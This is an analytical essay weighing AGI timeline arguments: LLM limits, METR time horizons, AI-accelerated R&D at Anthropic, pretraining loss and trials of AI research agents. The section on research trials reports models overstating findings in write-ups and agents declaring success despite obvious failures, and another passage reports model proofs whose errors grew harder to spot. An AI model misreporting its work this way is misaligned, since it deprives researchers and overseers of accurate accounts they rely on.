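A claim that LLMs can never do something is false as soon as one of them does it. But the claim that LLMs have everything AGI needs covers a whole list of abilities, and a single success settles only one or two of them. For example, someone who runs a small laboratory has to:

- form hypotheses and test them
- write programs to analyse the data
- remember in June what went wrong in March
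- keep a two-year project going when a supplier goes bankrupt
- come up with a new concept when the old ones don't fit
- decide which question deserves the two years.

The invented worlds of DiscoverPhysics test the first two abilities and part of the fifth. A perfect score would be little evidence about the rest, except to the extent that abilities improve together. Suppose someone thinks more training has an 85% chance of producing each of four untested abilities. The chance of getting all four is then about 52% (0.85^4) if they are independent, but 85% if training produces either all four or none.

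The researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen thinks that lists of this kind are misleading. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, he points out that a bridge holds weight because somebody knew how to build it, not merely because nothing stopped it. He reports a counterexample from the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who notes that farmers bred better animals for centuries without understanding what went on inside them. Benson-Tilsen replies that breeders were choosing among animals that evolution had already made to work, and that AI developers have nothing equivalent to start from.

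They do have one candidate, which is everything people have written. One of the main questions in a long debate between Benson-Tilsen and another researcher, Abram Demski, was whether human text contains enough of human thinking.

### "What justifies this induction?"

In a written exchange with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, published in July 2025, Demski initially gave a 50–60% probability that superintelligence would arrive by about 2030. Benson-Tilsen gave a less than 4% chance that the AI companies' current work would lead to AGI by then.

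Demski began by saying that GPT-1 wrote roughly like a child in elementary school in 2018, GPT-4 like an undergraduate in 2023, and Claude 3 Opus like a graduate student a year later. He argued that it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped right around human level. Benson-Tilsen answered that it would be no coincidence, because the models learn from text that humans wrote. Demski conceded that this defeated the argument as he had stated it.

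Demski's better argument was that companies keep changing how they train models, and each change raises the limit on what the models can do. A model that imitates text can at best match what people write. If it also learns from people's ratings, it can at best match what people can recognise as good. Rewarding it for verified answers raises the limit again, to whatever somebody can test, which may be far beyond what anybody can do. OpenAI had introduced the last two changes within about two years of each other, so Demski expected more changes like them.

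Benson-Tilsen asked what justified this induction. He compared it to noticing that carriages had gone from one horse to two, four and eight, and concluding that a horse-drawn carriage would soon pull a skyscraper. Vehicles did become far more powerful, but only because people invented other kinds of engine. He also thought the recent surge came from using nearly all human text, which nobody can do again. Demski replied that AI could soon combine all the published ideas about AI and turn them into working code. A professor's design for a new kind of system might take several generations of students 30 years to build. If AI cut that to a few weeks, people could try all the untested designs, even if the AI had no original ideas.

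They also disagreed about what the training data contains. Mathematicians publish finished proofs and leave out nearly all their failed attempts and half-formed hunches, so Benson-Tilsen doubted that a model could learn how discovery works from reading the proofs. Demski thought LLMs would learn enough about it anyway. Since then, training with verified rewards has weakened Benson-Tilsen's objection for mathematics, because the model makes its own attempts, including failed ones, and learns which kinds succeed.

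When an LLM does something that seemed to require general intelligence, people raise their opinion of the LLM. Benson-Tilsen thinks they should also lower their estimate of how much general intelligence the task required. He therefore also regards "doing science" as too loose a category to support an inference. The category includes both a model recovering an altered law of gravity and Darwin's work. "Programming" is similarly loose, covering both moving a button on a web page and inventing a new algorithm. Most work in either category is much less demanding than the best.

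Demski called this a god-of-the-gaps argument, because people can always redefine creativity as whatever AI hasn't done yet. He asked for concrete predictions and perhaps a benchmark. Benson-Tilsen thought benchmarks were a poor test because they favour short, similar tasks with clear scores, but he named three things that LLMs probably wouldn't do in the next few years. They wouldn't come up with many mathematical concepts as interesting as those of human mathematicians, do insightful science on their own, or match the models of the day with 1/300 as much training data. The second prediction relies on the category he distrusts, and it looks the weakest after the proofs of 2026. A supporter could still say that people chose the problems, so the models weren't working on their own.

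Demski had also faced an objection at an earlier live debate, where an audience member, Mateusz Bagiński, compared AI research to whack-a-mole. Researchers might fix each fault that sceptics name, only for another to appear, because the faults share a source that nobody has found. Demski answered that it is fine for AI developers to fail, since they can always try again. That is true if they have unlimited time, but Bagiński pointed out that Demski's forecast was for 2030.

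By the end, Demski had lowered his probability of superintelligence by 2030 to about 30%. He now thought it would happen only if one or two more changes in training were enough, or if scaling alone achieved it before the money ran out around 2028. Benson-Tilsen still saw no basis for a probability that high.

One of their questions now has a fairly clear answer. In 2025 Demski found that LLMs' proofs of new theorems usually contained a basic error, and that each new version only made the error harder to spot. He guessed that the cause was training that rewards answering over admitting ignorance, not a limit of the architecture. In 2026 models proved long-open conjectures in a form that Lean accepts, so he was right that the fault wasn't fundamental. The remaining disagreement is about abilities that proofs don't test.

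### Learning that lasts beyond one session

Companies normally stop changing a model's weights before they release it, so whatever the model works out in a session is lost afterwards unless somebody saves it as text. A reader of the Tsvi dialogue argued that LLMs lack almost nothing except learning after release and long-term memory. His example was Claude playing the video game *Pokémon*, where it kept getting stuck. Demski thought Claude couldn't see that it was going round in circles because it had to keep summarising its history to save space.

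Science tests miss this because each run starts afresh, often by design, as when ARIA blocked access to the logs of earlier runs.

Scaffolds now supply part of what is missing. Tycho, the system that completed the public ARC-AGI-3 games, stores what it has learned about a game in a program that it can run and correct. Agents that finish large software projects must also be keeping much of what they learn in files. But written notes work best for knowledge people can put into words. A technician can write down that a balance drifts in damp weather, but she can't easily explain how she knows at a glance that a trace looks wrong, and a model that reads her notes each morning won't acquire that skill from them.

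Benson-Tilsen warns against concluding that AGI just needs memory, because most examples of an idea are far cruder than what people imagine when they name it. He makes the same complaint about self-play, in which a program learns by playing against itself, because children and evolution do something much richer. Similarly, a file of notes is a simple kind of memory, but human learning changes how a person sees the next problem. Notes may be enough for most office work, but a scientist who must develop intuition for a new field over several years probably needs more.

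### Long and messy projects

Another commenter told Benson-Tilsen that he had missed the strongest objection, that LLMs are bad at getting things done. In mid-2025 Claude could not run a vending-machine business without making terrible decisions, and the commenter thought a high-school student would do better. The commenter said he would put at least 75% on short timelines if he saw AI handle such work competently. When someone asked what would count, he agreed that reliably handling realistic software tasks of 8–16 hours would change his mind.

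Tests set in invented worlds measure little of this. A session in DiscoverPhysics lasts at most 16 rounds, nothing changes while the model is thinking, and nobody gives the model incorrect information, such as a wrong invoice.

Software agents have improved greatly since then, at least on tasks that are easy to check. Forecasters often describe an agent by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks the agent can complete with a given reliability. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026, the horizon for software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas will be years to decades at 50% reliability, but only hours or days at 90%.

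If a model had a constant chance of failing in each hour of work, its 90% horizon would be about 15% of its 50% horizon (ln 0.9 ÷ ln 0.5 ≈ 0.15). A 50% horizon of one working year, or about 2,000 hours, would then imply a 90% horizon of about 300 hours. Redwood's forecast is far below that, so the models must fail some fairly short tasks outright, and the slow accumulation of slips can't be the main problem. *4 Scenarios and 2 Modifiers*, a sceptical essay from later in 2025, similarly observes that each new model, whatever its time horizon, still fell for some trick riddles that take a person a minute or two.

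So the commenter's condition has arguably been met for software that comes with good tests, but his word "realistic" leaves room for doubt. Wiblin (2026) surveys attempts to measure messier work, including a real shop and a real café where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. He finds that models still struggle, and counts the gap between clean and messy work among the four biggest open questions in AGI forecasting. *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* forecasts that AI could be vastly superhuman at mathematics for several years while people remain better at most white-collar jobs. A good result in science is weak evidence against that forecast, because people who accept the forecast expect good results too.

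### Concepts that other people can use

Benson-Tilsen said that a model inventing interesting new concepts would shorten his timelines far more than most other results. His example was a model that came up from scratch with Cantor's diagonal argument, which shows that some infinite sets are larger than others.

*4 Scenarios and 2 Modifiers* gives a good reason to think that an LLM could settle a famous conjecture without inventing anything. People can keep only about seven things in mind at once and can learn only a small part of mathematics in a lifetime, so a hard problem often forces them to invent a shortcut. An LLM can hold a long argument in its context and draw on a vast number of obscure theorems, so it may be able to assemble a proof from existing parts where a person would have had to create a new part. The essay concludes that LLMs could automate formal mathematics without becoming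 AGI, because checking whether one formula implies another is a different task from inventing probability theory.

The proofs of 2026 mostly fit this account. The disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture combined known theorems from a distant field. In October OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a step towards the Riemann hypothesis itself. Jonathan Keating of Oxford said in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026) that the proof uses many ideas that mathematicians had toyed with but never put together. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* quotes OpenAI's Noam Brown as saying of the company's model that "Astra isn't building new branches of mathematics".

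The Riemann proof could be the exception. On a first look, Keating thought it used something "completely different". But mathematicians have to understand the proof before they can find a new concept in it. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) puts the unreleased explanation at about 60,000 pages. Alpöge has admitted that his original figure of over 250,000 was a joke and that most of the material is probably unnecessary. Kevin Buzzard, quoted in *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026), says that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

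Two philosophers, De Toffoli and Duede (2026), go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They argue that a proof has to give people insight, so the AI proofs don't qualify. Even if that definition is right, it doesn't help with the fourth step, because a proof that no human understands may still contain a powerful idea that a model could use.

A better test is whether anyone, human or machine, reuses something from these proofs to solve a different problem. Terence Tao, whom McBurnett also quotes, expects the valuable work to shift from finding the first proof of a theorem to finding the right one. If mathematicians extract a new concept from the Riemann proof and build on it, Benson-Tilsen's strongest objection will be much weaker. The evidence so far is that models can do impressive mathematics without clearly being able to create new concepts, so a proof is a poor test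 of that ability.

### Choosing the problem

A science test supplies the question, except where testers leave a model to explore freely, as in LongChang. People also supplied the question for most of the famous results. OpenAI gave an early version of Astra ten problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade, and says it spent less than $2,000 on each. Willison (2026) notes that the company didn't say how many other problems it had spent the same amount on without success. However many there were, people had chosen the problems, since a problem has to attract attention before anyone can say it has been stuck for ten years.

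People also chose some of the approaches, as Alpöge did for the Riemann proof. *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (Hindustan Times, 2026) quotes him as writing that Claude then "far outpaced me".

*An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis*, an opinion article in Live Science, argues that this kind of judgement will become scarce. It warns that AI could produce hundreds of thousands of variations on a theorem, nearly all of them correct and pointless. Training a model to have this judgement is difficult because the feedback comes late. An examiner in 1859 could not have scored Riemann's question, because its importance became clear only as other results came to depend on it. Developers can use experts' opinions instead, as the TASTE test of research judgement does, but then a model learns what experts like today.

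Some informed people still expect this weakness to disappear. In March 2025 Daniel Litt offered three-to-one odds that by 2030 AI would not autonomously produce papers as good as the best few of 2025 at a cost comparable to human experts'. A paper of that quality usually involves a well-chosen question as well as a correct answer. Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) reports that by February 2026, before the large proofs, he expected to lose the bet.

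Choosing problems may also be the easiest of these abilities to do without for a company that wants to automate AI research. A few experienced people can choose the problems while models do the work, although those people then limit how fast the research can go.

### How a forecast of failure has fared

In March 2025 Thane Ruthenis published *A Bear Case*, a forecast based on doubts like these. He expected that none of the known ways to improve LLMs would lead to AGI. Training with rewards would produce reliable tools for fixed tasks, but wouldn't generalise much beyond fields where answers are easy to verify. Larger models would bring subtle improvements. By the 2030s LLMs would be useful throughout the economy, but only as tools.

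His reason was his belief that LLMs could solve only problems whose solutions appeared in the training data, and problems very similar to those. He thought they seemed general only because nobody knows everything the data contains. The results of 2026 refute the literal version of this view, because no training data contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A weaker version, in which models combine known ideas in new ways but rarely produce new ideas, is still consistent with most of the record.

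His specific predictions have done worse. He wrote that LLMs were still as terrible as GPT-3.5 at staying on target over long tasks, and that software agents broke down once a program became complicated. A year and a half later, agents often complete enormous software projects when tests can check the work. He also predicted that reports of AI making discoveries by itself would turn out to be misleading or cherry-picked. That was reasonable for the examples he discussed. In one, scientists had given a model a question they already knew had an easy answer. But the prediction was wrong about the unit distance proof, in which a general-purpose model disproved what most specialists believed. His prediction about fields without easy checks seems to have held up better, judging by the café and the shop.

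Ruthenis made an important exception for mathematics. If AI solved it, he said, that might invalidate the rest of his predictions, though he didn't expect it to happen. AI hasn't solved mathematics, but it has come far closer than he thought likely. Sceptics who now say that mathematics never mattered much aren't just making an excuse after the fact, because *4 Scenarios and 2 Modifiers* said so well before the results of 2026. It gave an 80% chance that LLMs would neither become AGI nor lead to anything dramatic by automating their own improvement, and argued that they could master formal mathematics anyway. That prediction deserves credit, but it also means we can't use further proofs of known conjectures to decide between this view and its rivals.

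*A Bear Case* also argues that LLMs' need for ever more elaborate scaffolding is evidence that they lack the seed of general intelligence. If they had it, Ruthenis says, the crude agent programs of 2023 would have brought it out. This argument is weak, because a capable person also performs badly without a notebook or a computer. And the unit distance proof came from a model with no scaffold to guide its search.

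Even so, Ruthenis was not predicting a distant AGI. He guessed that the missing insights were few and would take 5 to 15 years.

### If AGI needs a new paradigm

Scott Alexander thinks that even a sceptic who believes LLMs are a dead end should take short timelines seriously. He has in mind Yann LeCun, who expects that the first AGI may use deep learning but won't be an LLM, and Gary Marcus, who wants to combine deep learning with something else. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus says that neurosymbolic AI, a hybrid of neural networks and older methods based on explicit rules, is on the rise and that faith in scaling as a route to AGI has faded.

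In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted for t years will probably last about t more. In one version, the chance that it lasts more than r further years is t/(t + r). The transformer appeared nine years ago, so this gives even odds of an equally large advance within nine years and a 25% chance within three, since the chance of a longer wait is 9/(9 + 3) = 75%. For an advance as large as modern deep learning, which is 16 years old, the 25% point comes after about five years. Alexander therefore says that someone who thinks AGI needs either kind of advance should give a 25% chance that it will come in the next three to five years.

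Lindy's law is a crude rule. In 2018, one year after the transformer, it would have given even odds of a comparable advance by 2019, and by Alexander's own reckoning none has arrived yet. *4 Scenarios and 2 Modifiers* makes the simpler assumption that breakthroughs arrive at random, so the time since the last one doesn't affect the chance of another. On Alexander's list, the three gaps between the first neural networks in the 1950s and the transformer in 2017 average about 20 years. At that rate, the chance of an advance within five years is 1 − e^(−5/20), or 22%. Lindy's law gives 36% for the same period. Both figures are high enough to support his main point.

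The more serious problem is assuming that a single advance would be enough. *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* treats AGI as the product of several ideas, some of which depend on earlier ones. Benson-Tilsen suggests modelling the wait for AGI as the sum of several random waits, but doesn't claim to know how many. If two advances must come in sequence, the chance that both arrive within five years is 1 − e^(−λ)(1 + λ), where λ is five divided by the average wait for each advance in years. The table gives the chance that all the missing advances arrive within five years.

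| Missing advances | Average wait 20 years | Average wait 10 years | Average wait 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 22% | 39% | 63% |
| Two | 3% | 9% | 26% |
| Three | 0.2% | 1% | 8% |

Alexander expects advances to come faster than in the past, because the number of AI researchers has grown at an unprecedented rate and AI itself will soon contribute. Benson-Tilsen doubts that this helps much, since many of the new researchers work on variations of the same ideas and adding people does not easily speed up a long chain of insights. In the table, doubling the pace raises the chance of making one missing advance from 22% to 39%, but if two are missing, the chance of making both at the doubled pace is 9%.

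They also differ on how long a new idea would take to become useful. The transformer took five years to lead to ChatGPT, but Alexander thinks companies spent most of that time building up computing power, which they now have. *4 Scenarios and 2 Modifiers* says a better approach is at least five years away if it requires major changes to the architecture and training, but that one simple trick might be enough.

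Alexander's last argument is that companies have had little reason to look for a new approach while scaling still works. If scaling stopped working, he thinks they would try the proposals they already have, and after a few months progress would resume where it left off. This assumes that one of those proposals works. Benson-Tilsen agrees that technology often advances smoothly because one idea takes over from another, but a record of smooth progress includes only the ideas that arrived in time.

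The word "paradigm" doesn't specify how many ideas are missing. At the historical pace, the chance of finding them all within five years is about a hundred times higher if one is missing than if three are.

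## From a capable architecture to a date

Even if LLMs can reach AGI without a new kind of breakthrough, the date depends on the speed of progress. If AGI was ten years away at the 2024 rate of progress, it would arrive in 2034 at that rate and in 2029 at twice that rate. Nobody has measured how much more progress AGI requires, so most of the argument is about speed.

People who expect AGI soon give two reasons for thinking progress is fast. They say that models steadily become reliable at tasks they could at first do only occasionally, and that AI systems have begun to speed up AI development.

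### From occasional success to reliability

METR's time horizons, usually given for a 50% success rate, are the best numbers for checking eggsyntax's claim about reliability. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) explains that METR's staff record how long human experts take over each task and then give the same tasks to AI agents. If a model usually fixes bugs that take an expert ten minutes but rarely writes programs that take an expert a week, its horizon is between the two.

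To find it, METR fits a curve of this form to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time. The same curve gives an 80% horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds four times out of five.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which was released in November 2025. These figures give b a value of about 0.58. On the same curve, the model would be 90% reliable on tasks of about seven minutes and 99% reliable on tasks of about seven seconds. The seven-second figure extrapolates far beyond the data, but many jobs do require 99% reliability.

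For several years the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months, and The Star reports that it has recently doubled every three to four months. The horizon grows 3.3-fold each year at the slower pace and about 11-fold at the faster one.

eggsyntax's claim follows if the whole curve moves towards longer tasks without changing shape. The 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 is 10.7 times its 80% horizon, a gap of 3.4 doublings. Tasks that a model now completes half the time would therefore be completed 80% of the time by its successors in about one year at the faster pace, or two at the slower. Getting from 50% to 99% would take 11.3 doublings, or between three and seven years. Predicting the schedule therefore requires knowing which pace will continue and how reliable the work has to be.

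The curve may also change shape. The Decoder notes that the 80% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was about the same as for older models, even though its 50% horizon was the longest recorded. It had improved at long tasks without becoming more reliable at short ones. One model is weak evidence, but the pattern fits Redwood Research's forecast of far longer horizons at 50% reliability than at 90%.

Extending both trends from Claude Opus 4.5 gives the dates below, counting a working month as 167 hours and a working year as 2,000.

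| Task length and reliability | Doubling every 3.5 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One working month, 50% | Spring 2027 | Late 2028 |
| One working month, 80% | Spring 2028 | Late 2030 |
| One working year, 50% | Mid-2028 | Late 2030 |
| One working year, 80% | Spring 2029 | Late 2032 |

The starting point is also uncertain. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a 95% interval of 2.7 to 10.4 hours for that model's 50% horizon on METR's current set of tasks. The top of that range is nearly two doublings above the bottom, or about seven months of progress on the faster trend and fourteen on the slower.

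A newer model would be a better place to start, but the newest are the hardest to measure. In January, METR (2026) wrote that its task set had relatively few tasks the latest models could not do. According to Metavert, as of early October the last logged update to METR's results was from May. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that the staff may skip some releases.

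The choice of tasks matters at least as much as the trend. Redwood Research expects a 50% horizon of a year or more by the end of 2026, well ahead of the fastest date in the table, but only for software that is easy to check. METR chose its tasks to cover research and software engineering skills, so a model could reach the bottom row of the table and still be unable to run the café.

Whether the faster pace lasts depends on its cause. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three of four measures of AI capability, apparently beginning with the first reasoning models. Developers had used little computing power for reinforcement learning before then, so they could multiply that amount quickly. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of their computing power, it can grow only as fast as the total, and the pace should drop. But if AI is now helping to build AI, the pace should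 keep rising.

### METR's study of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence that AI is speeding up its own development comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks, METR staff, equivalent to two and a half people working full time, studied Anthropic's internal records and held about fifteen interviews. They did not run their own tests of the company's unreleased models.

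The main measure is an index that combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points on it at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. It guesses that help from AI accounts for about 80% of the current increase over the old rate, though it thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025.

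The interval understates the uncertainty. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR's staff also had to assume how the difficulty of the test questions is distributed. Other assumptions, most of which fit the data about equally well, give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When the staff included models from every developer, they got 1.4 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores suggested, which would exaggerate the later rise, or the company may tune its models less to benchmarks than its rivals do. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Some of the team disagreed with this judgement.

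Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes METR to be implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the published part. But METR says much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the redactions are a reason for wider uncertainty in both directions.

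The weakest number is the 80%. The commenter nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the pace of improvement in OpenAI's models also doubled in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models and coding agents were too weak to be the cause. Anthropic's pace doubled in late 2025. Each company has sped up once, by about the same factor, so he asks why Anthropic's speedup can't be explained by its later use of the same training method.

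His account explains the timing well and fits METR's own view of late 2025. After 2024, OpenAI's models improved at a higher but steady rate, so on his account Anthropic's should now do the same. If AI is the main cause, the rate should instead rise again in 2027 as the models get better at helping. Until then, a figure of 80% deserves little confidence, and about half would be just as easy to defend.

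Other ways of drawing the line still show some acceleration. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's graph and found that a line also fits quite well if it jumps once, when Anthropic's larger Mythos models arrived, and then rises 1.63 times as steeply as before.

### What a speed-up of 1.7 does to a forecast

The part of the speed-up that METR attributes to AI is simple to work out. A rate of 1.9 exceeds the old rate by 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72. If only AI's contribution had changed, progress would be running at

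1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7

times its former speed. Five years of progress at the old pace would then take 5 ÷ 1.7 ≈ 2.9 years. With METR's lower figure of 1.3 and the same 80%, the multiplier is 1.24 and the five years take four. With its upper figure of 3, the multiplier is 2.6 and they take 1.9. If AI causes only half of an excess of 0.9, the multiplier is 1.45 and they take 3.4.

A steady multiplier on the pace of progress shortens every forecast in the same proportion, so people who disagreed before still disagree afterwards. With a multiplier of 1.7, somebody who thought AGI was 20 years away now expects it in about 12. Only people who already thought it was less than 8.5 years away now expect it within five.

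A multiplier that keeps growing gives very different results. In one calculation, the AI Futures Project assumes that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.2 in May 2026 and 1.7 in November. At that rate, the multiplier would double every year. The table compares the cases.

| Distance to AGI at the old pace | Steady 1.24 | Steady 1.7 | 1.7 now, doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.6 years | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
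| 5 years | 4.0 years | 2.9 years | 1.6 years |
| 10 years | 8.1 years | 5.9 years | 2.3 years |
| 20 years | 16.1 years | 11.8 years | 3.2 years |

In the last column, the starting distance hardly matters. Someone who thought AGI was 20 years away and someone who thought it was five years away end up with dates 19 months apart. So the date depends mostly on whether the multiplier will keep growing, and we can't tell that from two uncertain estimates six months apart.

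### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

In November, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* disclosed how well the company's models since GPT-3.5 have predicted text after pretraining, the stage before any training with rewards. The measure is log-perplexity, also called loss:

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p_i

The text has N tokens (words or pieces of words), and p_i is the probability the model gave the i-th token before seeing it. A lower score is better. On a sample of OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, so the geometric mean of the probabilities they gave the right tokens was 37% for GPT-3.5 and 40% for GPT-4. The latest models score below 0.8, which corresponds to more than 45%.

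*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen at a rate of 0.156 a year since February, about seven times as fast. Going from 0.8 to 0.7 would take four and a half years at the old rate and under eight months at the new one.

The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI attributes the steep drop mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and only partly to automation, though the drop looks like striking evidence of AI accelerating itself. The commenter gw (2026) gives a plausible history in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The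 company could then apply everything it had learned during those years, using computing power it already had. On this account, the drop will slow once OpenAI has used up that backlog of research.

The loss is also a poor guide to what models can do. thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that it barely differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. In those years models learned to reason at length and their time horizons doubled repeatedly, mostly because of reinforcement learning, which the loss doesn't measure. If models could improve rapidly while the loss stayed nearly flat, a steep fall in the loss doesn't show that AGI is approaching seven times as fast. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's own falling curve in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and also stresses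 that it covers only the first stage of training.

We couldn't predict when AGI will arrive even from a perfectly steady loss curve, because nobody knows what loss AGI requires. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, says it wasn't clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss level. OpenAI's models began to produce important mathematics after the company upgraded to one that scored about 0.76. Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but he doesn't know what they will be. At the present rate, going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months.

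He does see mathematics as a preview of AI research. Simple ideas in deep learning have often gone unnoticed for years, so he thinks models could produce many pretraining advances in quick succession as soon as 2027. If that happened, the multiplier would grow. But researchers can't verify a new pretraining idea with a checker like Lean. They have to test it in an expensive training run.

### The AI Futures Project's forecast

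The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, revised its forecasts on 10 November in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The forecasters now all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development by much. This means AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which meets or exceeds this report's definition of AGI. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines in the group, gave even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029.

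METR's study was their biggest single reason for the change. They used several methods to get from it and other data to a date.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
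| Extend the growth in AI's help with research per benchmark point | July or December 2027 |
| Run their full model and keep only the runs with a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The dates agree fairly well, but the methods share much of their evidence. Several depend on Anthropic's staff surveys, its records of automation or METR's study of the company, so an error in that data would shift several dates at once. Most of the methods also extrapolate from a trend that covers about a year. The February date becomes later when the team also requires the runs to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May.

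The result is even more surprising given Lifland and colleagues' old model, whose most aggressive version had, three months earlier, given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up as large as 1.7 by November. They conclude that the model was wrong and say they have not worked out why. Some of the surprise should instead lower confidence in the 1.7. Even if a report like METR's is five times as likely when the true figure is that high, it raises a 4% probability only to about 17%. The forecasters may have had good reasons to distrust their old model, but the new dates depend on a measurement that could easily be 1.4 and an attribution that could easily be half.

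nostalgebraist and gw made their objections to the data, not to this forecast, but both would weaken it. If reasoning models arriving late at Anthropic explain most of its speed-up, AI's part in it is small and the steep growth that the forecasters extend never happened. There is also a gap between the measurement and the milestone. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, whereas a Superhuman AI Researcher has to decide which tasks are worth specifying.

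Their full model makes an assumption about that skill. In its typical run with a 1.7 speed-up, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. Several groups have studied how well AI does research without human direction, and their results make that assumption hard to believe.

### Trials of AI doing AI research

Epoch AI ran one of the most direct trials, reported in October 2026. It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human-designed one they had not seen, and paid for thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models also overstated their findings in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but these models already knew about the human method.

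That comparison is a little unfair to the models. The human method became the standard because it worked, and many researchers must have tried ideas in the same period that gained nothing. The 15% figure therefore comes from comparing one AI attempt with the best of an unknown number of human attempts. Famous AI proofs are selected in a similar way, which makes them look better than typical ones.

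A trial by the AI company Prime Intellect required less originality. Its agents tried to reduce the number of training steps in a version of the nanoGPT speedrun from a starting point of 3,290. The human record was 2,600. The agents had no internet access, so they could not copy recent entries. No run produced a fundamentally new method, and everything that worked resembled something in the literature. Still, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 were far better than the other models at choosing experiments, carrying them out and interpreting noisy results. A great deal of progress in AI comes from combining known ideas well, so a model could speed up research considerably without inventing anything.

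Kirgis and colleagues tested more open-ended work in July, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions of two strong papers that were not yet public, gave each question to a well-equipped agent, and had the original authors judge the results. The agents did all the engineering, but the authors rejected both results. This method avoids two weaknesses of submitting AI papers to conferences, where reviewers are overworked and inconsistent, and nobody learns how many papers failed before one was accepted. However, two questions are a very small sample, and people who have just finished a paper may judge other work on its subject harshly. The team plans to repeat the exercise regularly, according to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, which identifies creativity and judgement as the main things the agents lack.

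Trehan and Chopra's earlier study, *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (January 2026), describes four attempts to produce a machine-learning paper from start to finish with a chain of six LLM agents. Three failed during implementation or evaluation. The other produced a paper that passed review at an experimental conference for work with AI authors. The agents drifted away from the planned method when it became difficult and declared success despite obvious failures. These agents are old by now. They failed at engineering that the agents of July managed without help.

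Judgement has not clearly improved in the same way. In August, Baig, Joren and Benton published TASTE, a test in which models choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. On 92 pairs, the best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human experts. With so few pairs, the 95% interval is about 50% to 70%, so that model may have been guessing. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. Choosing between written proposals is only one part of research taste, and experts disagree about a quarter of the time. But these scores are no evidence that models judge research as well as a median researcher does.

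The trials don't contradict METR's estimate of present speed. Staff at Anthropic told METR that AI mainly assists people and rarely makes fully autonomous contributions. One said that researchers used to skip experiments that would take a day or two to set up, and that they now try far more ideas. AI's labour is enough to raise the pace even when people supply the judgement. The public record of algorithm improvements, mostly flat up to August, doesn't rule out a faster pace either, because companies keep their best methods to themselves.

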